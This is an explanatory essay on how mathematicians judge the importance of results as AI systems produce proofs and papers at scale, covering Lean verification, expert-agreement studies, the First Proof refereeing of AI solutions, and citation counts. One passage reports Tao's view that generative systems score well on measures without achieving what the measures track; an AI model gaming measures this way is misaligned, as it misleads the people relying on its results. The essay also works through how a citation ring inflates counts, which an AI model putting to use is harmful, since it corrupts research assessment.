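# Measures of mathematical importance when experts cannot judge the work

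## What do mathematicians mean by an important result, and why use a proxy for it?

The importance of a mathematical result is how much it matters to the rest of mathematics and to the people who use mathematics. Journals, prize committees and universities have to judge importance but cannot measure it directly, so they rely on things that are easier to observe: what experts think of the result, how often later papers cite it, whether it bears on a famous open problem, and how much later work depends on it. Researchers have recently added quantities computed from the text of a statement and its proof.

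For a long time, new results arrived slowly enough for mathematicians to sort them by reading them and talking to each other. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers at once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* estimates that it runs to about 250,000 pages. Software increasingly determines whether such work is correct, but mathematicians have nothing comparable for deciding which of it deserves their attention.

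### Definitions, theorems, conjectures and theories

A definition fixes what a word means. A whole number is even if it is twice another whole number.

A theorem is a statement that has a proof, an argument that covers every case. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* illustrates this with the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Trying a few pairs only suggests the pattern. To prove it, we can write any two even numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number.

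A conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed without a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Despite its name, it was a conjecture for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. A named conjecture is one that mathematicians know by name or that appears on a recognised list of problems.

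A theory is a connected body of definitions, theorems and methods. A small example is the arithmetic of remainders, which treats two whole numbers as the same if they leave the same remainder on division by a fixed number m. With m = 2, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even becomes 0 + 0 = 0. With m = 4, every square leaves remainder 0 or 1, so the sum of two squares leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2. Since 1,000,003 leaves remainder 3, it is not the sum of two squares, and we know this without searching through possible pairs. A good theory makes many questions easy in this way, including questions that its inventors never asked.

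### Correct, hard and important

Whether a result is correct, how hard it was to get and how much it matters are separate judgements, but people often confuse them.

Correctness is the one quality of a result that a machine can judge in place of experts. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is now the usual language for such proofs, and its main shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A small piece of the software, the kernel, tests each step of a proof against the rules. This requires no understanding of what the proof is about, and a very long proof only takes more computing time. The Lean and Mathlib communities could therefore certify 17 million lines of code within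 a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The kernel itself could have a fault, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another (*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Hindustan Times).

People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. The statement is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still process it without an error, and only an attempt to prove it would fail. A competent reader catches this mistake in seconds, but mistakes are harder to catch when the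 statement depends on a lot of new code. One recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Sometimes the code does not state the main theorem at all. This was true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, though OpenAI had never claimed that the code for those theorems did so.

With that proviso, a proof checker can establish correctness mechanically, but it cannot judge importance. The mathematician Kit Yates gives an example in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. A program could prove that the square of a multiple of 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of a multiple of 3 is divisible by 9, and so on forever. Lean would accept every proof, but one general statement covers them all: if n = km, then n² = k²m². A mathematician sees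 immediately that the general statement is worth having and the ten-thousandth special case is not. Lean's kernel accepts both because it tests only whether the steps follow.

Edward Huntington, who studied systems of axioms in the early twentieth century, saw that axioms don't determine which questions mathematicians ask or which concepts they name. Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, quotes him on the algebra of "and" and "or". The axioms imply that a(b ∨ c) equals ab ∨ ac, but they don't require anyone to ask what a(b ∨ c) equals, or to single out one combination of the basic symbols and name it ∨. Huntington attributed both choices to human volition.

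Difficulty is also distinct from importance. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis says that what he considers his second-best theorem was shockingly easy to prove, taking a few pages of ordinary algebra once the preliminaries were in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later became the key ingredient in his solution of a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He thinks the definitions were the better work.

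Difficulty without much importance is just as easy to find. A group is a set with a way of combining its elements that is associative, has a neutral element and lets every element be undone by an inverse; the whole numbers under addition form one. Venkatesh reports that a theorem-proving program called OTTER helped to show that a single equation is enough to define a group:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

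In any group, the left side simplifies to u in a few lines. The converse, that this one equation implies all the laws of a group, took a mechanical proof of about thirty lines, and a reader would struggle to follow the steps between the first three. The result is correct and was hard to prove, but Venkatesh says he could never use it in a course.

Mathematicians still had a decent reason to treat difficulty as a sign of importance. According to Bessis, solving a big conjecture used to certify that the solver had a new idea, since people rarely managed it any other way. Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, add that when every proof took painstaking effort, mathematicians naturally put that effort into problems their community found interesting. Both arguments depend on proofs being hard to produce.

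### What importance can consist of

Tao (2007), in *What is good mathematics?*, gives an open-ended list of 21 things that "good" can mean, from rigour and elegance to good teaching. He finds no agreed way to weigh them against each other. A field may need a theory if it has many unconnected results, or a solution to a problem if it already has plenty of theory. Importance is a narrower idea, and mathematicians who call a result important usually mean at least one of five things: it explains something, connects areas that had seemed separate, supplies methods, answers an old question, or is useful outside mathematics.

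Tao's case study, Szemerédi's theorem, has at least four of them. The theorem concerns sets that make up more than a vanishing share of the whole numbers, as the even numbers make up half. Any such set contains evenly spaced runs, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, of every finite length. This settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős and Pál Turán. Szemerédi's proof was intricate and few people found it easy to follow, but it contained a lemma about approximating very large networks by simple models, which other mathematicians used in graph theory and computer science. Hillel Furstenberg then proved the theorem again by translating it into a statement about systems that evolve over time, which connected two subjects and led to many further theorems. Mathematicians only gradually understood that the theorem holds because the objects involved can be split into a structured part and a random-looking part, and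 each handled separately. A committee that met the week after Szemerédi finished could have recognized that he had settled the conjecture, and perhaps that the lemma was useful, but it could not have foreseen the connection between subjects, the further theorems or the explanation of why the theorem holds.

Compressed sensing, which Nautilus describes, is a clear example of the fifth meaning, use outside mathematics. In the mid-2000s researchers showed that a computer can reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. MRI scans, which used to take up to half an hour, became much shorter.

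Some mathematicians value explanation above everything else. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think more clearly about mathematics, and he rejected a production quota of theorems. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and the calculation did not help them, and that it had little to do with doubt about the result. His view seems a fair account of what many mathematicians want, but it is too narrow as a definition of importance, because a result such as compressed sensing benefits a patient in a scanner whether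 or not anyone in the hospital understands it.

Much of this becomes clear only in hindsight, so mathematicians value taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions will prove important. Tao credits Erdős and Turán with it. Bartel van der Waerden had earlier proved a theorem that guaranteed evenly spaced runs in a related setting, but it gave enormous bounds on how far one might have to look for them. Erdős and Turán made their conjectures because they wanted better bounds. Szemerédi's proof did not provide them, because it used van der Waerden's theorem at two key points, but the question was still an excellent one. Mathematicians can therefore correctly predict that a question will be fruitful and still be wrong about what it will lead to.

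Whether a machine could have taste is in dispute. In a Fields Institute talk, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, Timothy Gowers set out to argue that a program unable to distinguish interesting statements from boring ones will be extremely limited in what it can prove. This is presumably because a long proof passes through intermediate statements, and a program that cannot tell which ones are useful will spend its search on the endless supply of true but useless ones. He added, there and at the Collège de France, that interest reflects objective features of how a statement fits into the rest of mathematics, so a computer could learn to recognise it. AI systems have since proved some of the most famous conjectures, so by Gowers's argument they can already make this distinction to some degree. Still, choosing steps that help towards a fixed goal is a narrower skill than choosing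 goals whose results other people will be using in thirty years.

### Proxies and their limits

A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of the thing they care about. The thing they care about, and cannot measure directly, is the target; here it is importance. Five proxies are in use or under trial:

- Expert opinion is the judgement of mathematicians who know the area, whether they give it as referees, as prize juries or in a survey.
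- A citation count is the number of later papers that refer to a result.
- A link to a named conjecture means that the result settles such a conjecture or makes progress on it.
- Downstream use is the use of a result or definition in later proofs, theories or applications.
- Computed features are quantities that a program extracts from a statement and its proof, including the rating that a language model gives when someone asks it how significant the result is.

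A proxy may work well for one kind of work and badly for another. Its tested range is the kinds and levels of work on which somebody has compared it with informed judgement. Suppose that citation counts agreed well with number theorists' opinions of papers in their field. That would be good evidence that they are a useful proxy for human papers in number theory, but weak evidence for logic, where people cite differently, and almost no evidence for a machine-made theory that no number theorist has read.

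A proxy is also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a goal. If mathematicians were paid per theorem, they could make a career of extending Yates's endless list of squares. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) explains why crude proxies worked for so long in mathematics. Solving a hard problem tended to produce a new technique, and the technique then gained a community, students, textbooks and eventually applications, so progress on one goal was usually progress on the others. He expects AI to break this connection for two reasons. Generative systems optimise for output that looks satisfactory, which makes them unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to track. The companies that build them also profit from the same quotable achievements that mathematicians had been using as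 proxies.

### Who can follow the work

How far anyone can check a proxy against actual importance depends on what experts can follow, and there are three distinct situations.

In the ordinary case, experts can follow both the statement and the proof. This covers nearly all past mathematics. Experts still disagree, and it may take them decades to see what a result was good for, but a researcher can test a proxy by comparing it with their judgement.

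In another case, experts can follow the statement but not the proof. This happened before AI with the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack equal spheres. The conjecture is easy to understand, but Hales's proof took hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculation, and after years of work the referees could not certify all of it, as The Indian Express recounts. The AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far more extreme case. When experts can follow only the statement, they can still tell whether the result answers an old question and work out what follows from it, but they cannot tell whether the proof explains anything or contains a method, like Szemerédi's lemma, that would be worth more than the theorem.

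The hardest case is when experts can follow neither, because the concepts themselves are new. Mathematicians already face a mild version of this. Thurston remarked that one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation, and illustrated this by describing the derivative in the language of advanced geometry, where most people who use derivatives every day would not recognise it. But a mathematician who is lost in a neighbouring field can ask someone who works there. If a machine built a theory for its own use, there might be no such person, and so no informed judgement to compare any proxy with.

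Venkatesh gives a reason to expect concepts of that kind. He compares his own solution of an olympiad problem with one found by AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n, and the only answer is a = b = 1. Venkatesh habitually works with remainders on division by a prime number, because division and logarithms behave there much as they do in school algebra and he can reuse what he already knows. AlphaProof immediately used remainders on division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime, so some of the familiar rules fail. People find that uncomfortable, but there is no particular reason it should matter to a machine. Experts can still follow this proof, since a trained number theorist can get from one argument to the other without much trouble,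 but they might not be able to follow a theory built from thousands of such choices.

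## How far do experts agree about importance and taste?

Expert opinion is the oldest proxy for importance, and researchers test the other proxies against it. This test works only to the extent that mathematicians agree with each other. If two number theorists rank the same ten papers in different orders, no score can match both rankings.

Studies of agreement have mostly measured judgments of beauty, usefulness or interest. These qualities are related to importance, but a result can have one without the others.

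### Rating the same proof

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty is not simplicity*, used a method from personality psychology. They asked a large group of mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how well each adjective in a long list described it. The adjectives fell into four groups, which Inglis and Aberdein called aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Ratings of beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated, contrary to the classical view of mathematical beauty.

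In that study everyone had a different proof in mind, so it could not show whether mathematicians would agree about the same one. To find out, Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, gave one short proof to 112 mathematicians, of whom 47 were doctoral students and most of the rest were faculty. The theorem says that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof starts with one of the points, P, and a line L that passes through at least two of the others but not through P, chosen so that the distance between P and L is as small as possible. If L contained three of the points, two of them would lie on the same side of the spot on L closest to P (one of them might be on the spot itself). Whichever of these two is nearer to the spot would then be closer to the line joining P to the other than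 P is to L, which contradicts the choice of P and L. So L contains exactly two points.

The proof came from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection inspired by Paul Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. The collection's editors called the proof "simply the best", but most participants disagreed. On an aesthetics scale from 4 to 20, about 60% placed it below the midpoint and 32% above. The participants fell into three clusters: 51 found the proof beautiful, precise and useful, 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and 36 gave it low marks for everything. Neither their field nor their career stage predicted their opinion.

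Careless answers don't explain this spread. A participant who called the proof ingenious also tended to call it striking and profound, and the answers within each of the four groups of adjectives were consistent by the usual statistical standard. On utility, the group closest to importance, about a third of the participants were again in the cluster that gave low marks. However, the participants judged only one proof, which was old and elementary.

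Rentuya Sa, a researcher at Loughborough University, points out that mathematicians who think beauty is a matter of fact, as G. H. Hardy and Erdős did, tend to expect experts to agree about it. But when experts agree, they may be influencing each other. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein report an experiment in which mathematicians' judgements of a proof's beauty tended to conform to other people's. A prize committee's unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than the same verdict reached separately by as many people.

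Experts agree more about extreme cases, but these also show that an equation can be useful even when mathematicians find it ugly. In 2014 the neuroscientist Semir Zeki and three colleagues had 15 mathematicians rate 60 equations from −5 for ugly to +5 for beautiful. The mathematicians most consistently rated Euler's identity, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, as beautiful and an infinite series for 1/π by Srinivasa Ramanujan as ugly. Each term of that series gives about eight more correct digits of π, and in 1985 Bill Gosper used it to compute 17 million digits, a record at the time.

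Interest is closer to what mathematicians mean by taste. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting they found problems from American school contests, on a scale from 0 to 100. They split the raters into two halves and averaged each half's ratings for every problem. The squared correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.87.

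That looks like strong agreement, but averaging hides much of the disagreement between individuals. If the ratings of two typical people have correlation ρ, then the averages of two separate groups of k people have correlation

r = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here r is the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85. Each half had roughly 15 people per problem, so ρ is about 0.27. Two individual raters would agree only weakly, and the averages of two panels of three would correlate at about 0.5. The raters were not research mathematicians, and the problems were not important. The researchers also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who are much stronger but not research mathematicians either. Still, if professional tastes vary nearly as much, a journal that consults two or three referees gets a noisy estimate of the whole field's opinion.

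### Thirty referees and 39 AI proofs

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, is a good test of how experts judge proofs written by AI. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Four AI systems had up to 24 hours to solve them without human help. One system returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, leaving 39 solutions.

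The organisers found thirty referees, three for each problem, and assigned two or three to each solution. The review was double-blind, and each solution carried a random animal name to hide which system had written it. Each referee rated a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection, and the editors combined the ratings into one verdict. Correctness counted most, but the referees also assessed whether the solution contained new ideas and commented on its exposition and citations.

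The referees seem to have agreed most of the time. In their written summaries, the editors report agreement on 24 solutions and a split over two. For the remaining 13, they give the verdict without saying how each referee voted. In one of the splits, a referee thought the solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions. In the other, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection.

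The rules encouraged agreement, though. The referees worked in the same building for two days and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points. The organisers also told them to call a revision minor rather than major if they were so confident a specialist could make the fix that nobody would need to check it. Even so, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some solutions were on the border between passing and failing, so the best system had solved either six or seven problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts had also disagreed about whether one AI proof from the project's less formal first round was valid.

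The referees' comments on matters of taste are more informative than their verdicts. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. Its authors thought the most important part of their solution was noticing a connection with a conjecture that was almost forty years old. All three referees judged the mathematics in the solution by ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates several language models, to be correct and novel, and they recommended minor revisions. But the solution missed that connection, and a reader could not learn this from the verdicts alone.

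Opinions about difficulty also varied with what people had read. Finding the example for Problem 1 had taken its authors several days, but one referee remarked that an expert who knew certain recent papers well enough could have solved it in a few hours.

Nobody asked the referees whether the problems were worth solving. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists correctness, exposition and attribution as the qualities to score in the next round, but not novelty. The project is therefore evidence that specialists can largely agree, under favourable conditions, on whether a proof of a few pages works, but it provides little evidence about whether they would agree on how much the result matters.

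### Theories that experts dismissed

In 1844 Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published a book on geometry in any number of dimensions. It contained much of what students now learn as linear algebra, along with a new way of multiplying geometric objects. August Möbius, who had worked on related ideas, declined to review it because he could not get through its philosophical passages. When Grassmann wanted a university post, the Prussian education ministry asked Ernst Kummer for an opinion of his work. Kummer judged the material good but its presentation deficient, and Grassmann remained a schoolteacher. The publisher eventually pulped about 600 unsold copies. In 1888 Giuseppe Peano drew on the book for his axioms for vector spaces, and Élie Cartan later made Grassmann's multiplication a basic part of his calculus of differential forms.

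Möbius and Kummer were certainly able enough to follow Grassmann's theory, but they were unfamiliar with his vocabulary. They had little reason to spend months learning it, since no theorem they already wanted depended on the theory.

Georg Cantor's critics had less trouble understanding him. Cantor proved in 1874 that no list can contain all the real numbers, so infinite sets come in different sizes. Leopold Kronecker thought that mathematicians should construct everything from the whole numbers in finitely many steps. By that standard, most of Cantor's theory was worthless, even to someone who understood it. Gösta Mittag-Leffler had supported Cantor and published his work, but in 1885 he asked Cantor to withdraw a paper that he thought had come about a hundred years too soon, because he wanted to see new results that the theory made possible. Set theory became part of the ordinary language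 of analysis and topology within about thirty years, but Mittag-Leffler didn't have that evidence in 1885.

We remember these cases because the theories succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of the theories that experts rightly ignored, so these cases show that good mathematicians can be badly wrong, but not how often. Mathematicians can also be too enthusiastic. William Rowan Hamilton thought that his quaternions, a four-dimensional number system, were as important for his century as the calculus had been for the seventeenth, and he spent the last two decades of his life on them. Quaternions are useful for describing rotations, but physicists came to prefer vectors for most purposes.

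### Does proving well require taste?

If experts are this unreliable, it would help if machines that are good at proving theorems could also identify which theorems are worth proving. Gowers gave some reason to hope for this when he argued at the Fields Institute that the two abilities go together. As a rough illustration, suppose that a proof passes through ten intermediate statements, and that at each stage a program could go on to any of a thousand true statements. A program that cannot identify the promising ones faces 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible routes. If it can narrow each choice to three, it faces 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

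On this view, systems that prove theorems at the highest level should also be good at choosing questions. So far they have mostly answered questions that people chose. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October. In August, Quanta Magazine (2026) described advances that included solutions to several problems posed by Erdős. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, calls the choice of problems a judgement call and expects humans to keep making it for a while (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*).

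This is weaker evidence against Gowers than it may appear, because the companies were asking for answers, and a system that nobody asks to pose questions will pose few, whatever its taste. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they propose no concrete way to test whether AI can find them.

Some evidence comes from easier mathematics. Mishra and colleagues had three language models invent 90 contest problems and discarded the invalid ones, and people found the rest engaging. When the models rated existing problems, however, the reasoning models among them hardly distinguished interest from difficulty. The squared correlation between their two ratings was 0.9 or higher, compared with an average of 0.47 for a human rater. A system that chose research problems this way would mostly choose hard ones. These were 2025 models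 judging school problems, so the finding may not carry over to current systems.

The First Proof referees saw a related weakness in the systems' writing, which tended to spell out routine steps in meticulous detail and hurry over the difficult ones. One referee described a correct solution as having its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems in the October round, but that a third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition. So even if Gowers is right about finding proofs, a good prover may not be able to tell which parts of a proof mathematicians would want to keep.

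A machine might also have useful taste that differs from ours. Erdős problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. People who had tried it reportedly began by restating it in terms of probability, while ChatGPT solved it in its original terms. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the solution to a chess opening that players had missed because of human aesthetics and convention. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting". If Lichtman is right, experts missed a good method because of the same taste that usually helps them find good questions, and they might undervalue a machine's concepts for the same reason.

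### Time, background and the ability to follow

An expert needs time to read a result, enough background to compare it with what is already known, and the ability to follow the argument. As the work gets longer and harder, experts usually run out of time before they run into the limits of their background or ability.

The second-batch solutions could be at most 12 pages long, so the 39 of them came to at most 468 pages. Thirty specialists refereed them in two days, which was a rush, since Scientific American says that refereeing a proof usually takes half a year or more. One solution to Problem 8 presented a crucial claim as a known fact, and the referees spent a lot of time on that claim before concluding that it was probably true but was not in the literature and would take substantial work to prove. At the same rate of 234 pages a day, the thirty specialists would need more than four years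 of working days to read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in its first, 250,000-page form. A proof checker can verify the proof for them, but they would still have to read it for its ideas.

The next thing judges lack is background knowledge. A solution to Problem 5 misapplied a published theorem at the crucial point, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. A referee of Problem 10 thought that only the limited number of experts in the area could understand one solution, and that one of them would need between two days and a week to rewrite it. An editor can look for such an expert and pay for the week, but there may be only a few candidates, and Castelvecchi reports that referees are already overstretched.

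The ability to follow an argument lasts longest, because a specialist with enough time can usually work through even a badly written one. A referee who cannot follow a proof knows it and can decline to rate it. But a referee who is short of time will often give a rating anyway, and may rely on what other people already think of the result.

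## What do citation counts say about a mathematical result?

A database can count citations with little effort and without taking up a referee's time, because authors already write reference lists. Each citation shows that an author knew of a paper and had some reason to name it, but not that the author read the paper, let alone that it was good.

Mathematicians have fairly few reasons to cite a paper. A proof depends on earlier theorems, and its author normally cites only the less familiar ones. Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Citations versus expert opinions*, name one other main reason, which is to persuade readers that the problem is interesting and deep. Chemists also cite papers to dispute them or to add evidence for a claim, which mathematicians seldom need to do.

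This ought to make a citation easier to interpret in mathematics than in other sciences, but Adler, Ewing and Taylor (2009) were doubtful. In *Citation Statistics*, their report for the International Mathematical Union and two partner bodies, which released it in 2008, they point out that many citations acknowledge no intellectual debt and only direct the reader to a convenient source for a standard fact. In a database of more than 3 million citations from mathematics journals, nearly 30% went to books. An author looking for a convenient reference may well choose work by someone famous, or a paper that covers several facts at once.

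### Few citations and long delays

Most mathematics papers collect very few citations. Richard and Sun (2021), in *Bibliometric analysis on mathematics*, counted the citations that more than 40,000 papers from 2005 had received by late 2020. After leaving out the most-cited 5%, they found a median of 3 citations for papers with one author and 6 for papers with more. When counts are this small, a few citations from one colleague can double them.

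Average citation counts make journals look more different than their individual papers are. Adler and colleagues compared two journals of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), using citations that appeared in 2005 to articles from 2000 to 2004. Articles in the *Transactions* had 0.846 citations on average, about twice the 0.434 for the *Proceedings*. But a hiring committee that assumed a *Transactions* paper had more citations than a *Proceedings* paper would be wrong for 62% of randomly chosen pairs, mainly because so many papers in both journals have no citations, which makes ties common.

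Citations also arrive slowly. About half of the citations in the database are to work from the previous ten years, a quarter are to work from the ten years before that, and so on. The impact factor, the usual score for journals, counts only citations to articles from the previous two years, which excludes about 90% of citations in mathematics.

Comparing citation counts between fields is even less reliable, because citation customs differ. *Measuring contextual citation impact of scientific journals* (2009) estimates that papers citing *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading mathematics journal, typically cite 2.86 recent articles, while papers citing *Molecular Cell* typically cite 22.21. Customs also differ within mathematics. In *Bibliometric Analysis of Senior US Mathematics Faculty* (2020), specialists in harmonic analysis have 1,120 citations on average and specialists in complex analysis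 have 613.

A low citation count may mean that nobody wanted a result, or that the result is so widely known that people no longer cite its source. Anyone can use the fact that no list contains all the real numbers without citing Cantor's 1874 paper, because readers learned it as students. Adler and colleagues call this "obliteration". Papers can lose citations much earlier if a review article covers them. McMahan and McFarland analysed millions of journal articles and found that papers generally lose a large part of their future citations this way, since authors cite the review instead.

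### Do citations agree with experts?

The best test of citation counts in mathematics uses a list of articles that experts chose soon after publication, before citations could influence them. From 1995 to 2006, the editors of *Mathematical Reviews*, which catalogues and reviews nearly all mathematical literature, gave "featured reviews" to 927 articles that they and their advisers considered especially important.

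Smolinsky and colleagues found 734 of these featured articles in the mathematics section of Web of Science, a large citation database. Of the 734, 122 were also among the 1,559 most-cited mathematics articles, the top 0.95%. A featured article was therefore about 17 times as likely as an average one to be highly cited, but most articles in each group were not in the other. The correlation between being featured and being highly cited was at most 0.11, although the different sizes of the two groups would have allowed 0.68. Smolinsky and colleagues conclude that citation counts and expert judgments are largely independent.

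Citations may still be useful despite this, depending on the task. Suppose we had to find the 734 featured articles among the 163,648 in the database, with time to read only 1,559. A random selection would contain about seven. The 1,559 most-cited articles contain 122, a great improvement for almost no effort, but we would still miss five out of six featured articles.

We also can't tell from the disagreement who was wrong. The editors had to judge within a year or two, and some of their choices probably led nowhere. Expert ratings are noisy as well. If two mathematicians' ratings correlate at 0.27, as they did for the people who rated contest problems, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with one mathematician's ratings at only √0.27, or about 0.52. Citations seem to correlate with peer judgement much more weakly than that. In the studies of other fields that Smolinsky and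 colleagues review, the correlations are mostly below 0.3.

Citation counts are a better measure when they are added up over many papers. Across twelve areas of mathematics, the number of highly cited articles and the number of featured articles correlated at 0.71. Citation totals for whole careers also agree somewhat with prizes. *The Average AMS fellow who died before Aug. 2022 lived 83.36 years* (2022) ranks deceased fellows of the society by citations. Three of the top four, Louis Nirenberg, Lars Hörmander and Michael Atiyah, had won a Fields Medal or an Abel Prize. But John Tate, another Abel laureate, came 13th with 5,626 citations, about a fifth of the 27,492 for Elias Stein, the harmonic analyst who came first. Vaughan Jones, a Fields medallist, came 25th.

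### How a citation ring works

The agreement between citation counts and prizes nearly disappeared once high counts brought rewards. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers, and one of the best-known university rankings uses it. Agricola, Heller, Schilders and colleagues examined the 89 mathematicians on the 2019 list in *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025). Only five had won any of 29 major prizes, which have 636 winners in total. None worked mainly in algebra or geometry. The most common affiliation, with 11 names, was China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics programme. About 16% of the typical listed mathematician's references were to their own earlier papers, compared with 8% for prizewinners.

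Some people reach the list by agreeing to cite each other, whether or not the papers are relevant. Others can buy citations from anonymous brokers, who offer authors a fee for each one. Databases may also count citations that don't appear in the citing paper. *Sneaked references* (2023) documents at least three journals whose publisher added undue references to the data that citation databases collect.

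Because citation counts in mathematics are low, a small citation ring can lift its members' papers into the top 1%. Suppose that ten mathematicians each publish one paper a year, and each paper cites the previous year's papers by the other nine. Every paper then gets nine citations in its first year, with no self-citations. According to Podlubny's *Clarivate returned Mathematics to the list of Highly Cited Researchers (HCR), but…*, nine citations were enough to put a 2024 mathematics paper in Clarivate's top 1% around the end of 2025, so all ten papers would qualify. If the members also cite each other's papers from two years back, each paper has 18 citations after two years. The threshold for a 2023 paper was 19, so one outside citation would be enough. Each paper would then contain 18 references to the ring's papers, which fits within the average of about 24 references that Richard and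 Sun found for 2015.

More generally, if a ring has n members who each publish p papers a year, and every paper cites all the other members' papers from the previous year, then each paper gets p(n − 1) citations and each member gets p²(n − 1) citations a year. In a ring of ten, each member gets 9 citations a year if everyone publishes one paper, and 36 if everyone publishes two. A ring therefore has a strong reason to split its work into as many papers as possible.

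Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list in November 2023. *Highly Cited Researchers 2023* (2023) explains that publication and citation rates in mathematics are so low that small increases can distort the picture of the whole field. Clarivate also discounts researchers who get more than half of their citations from co-authors. The ten mathematicians could pass that test by never writing a paper together, but Clarivate also looks for unusual group patterns.

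Mathematics returned to Clarivate's Highly Cited Researchers list in 2025. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025) reports that Clarivate had applied its filters more consistently and had asked Domingo Docampo, a mathematician who weights citations by the quality of their source, to check the names. His algorithm's results agreed with the selection. Arab News' *KAUST leads Saudi universities with 16 researchers on Clarivate’s 2026 Highly Cited* (2026) shows that mathematics is still a category.

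Filters can remove fraud, but a count of legitimate citations still doesn't measure importance. Podlubny notes that nine of the 65 mathematicians on the 2025 list were the main developers of one software library, deal.II. They had written eight papers about it together, seven of them to describe new versions. The library may well deserve its citations, but its developers made up 14% of the list.

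### When papers outnumber readers

These findings all come from papers that people wrote for other people to read, and they have not been tested on AI papers. It is too early to learn much from citations of the AI papers themselves, because OpenAI's 722 papers appeared in October 2026 and mathematicians often take years to cite a paper. A few citations can also greatly change a new paper's rank. According to Podlubny's figures, three were enough to put a paper from 2025 in the top 1%.

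So far, AI has not produced enough papers to overwhelm the literature. *Mathematical Reviews* adds over 125,000 items a year, so 722 papers are about as many as it adds in two days. If AI companies released 722 papers every day, or about 264,000 a year, human authors would have about three times as many papers to cite. If they treated human and AI papers alike, the average paper would get about a third as many citations from people as it does now.

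A worse problem is that a count of zero would be almost no evidence that a paper is unimportant. Imagine 1,000 papers, of which 50 are important, and mathematicians who have time to read only 50, picked at random. On average they would find two or three important papers and cite only those. About 997 papers would remain uncited, and 47 or 48 of them would be important. That is 4.8%, barely below the 5% among all 1,000 papers. If specialists had read every paper, a zero would have been decent evidence that the paper was unimportant.

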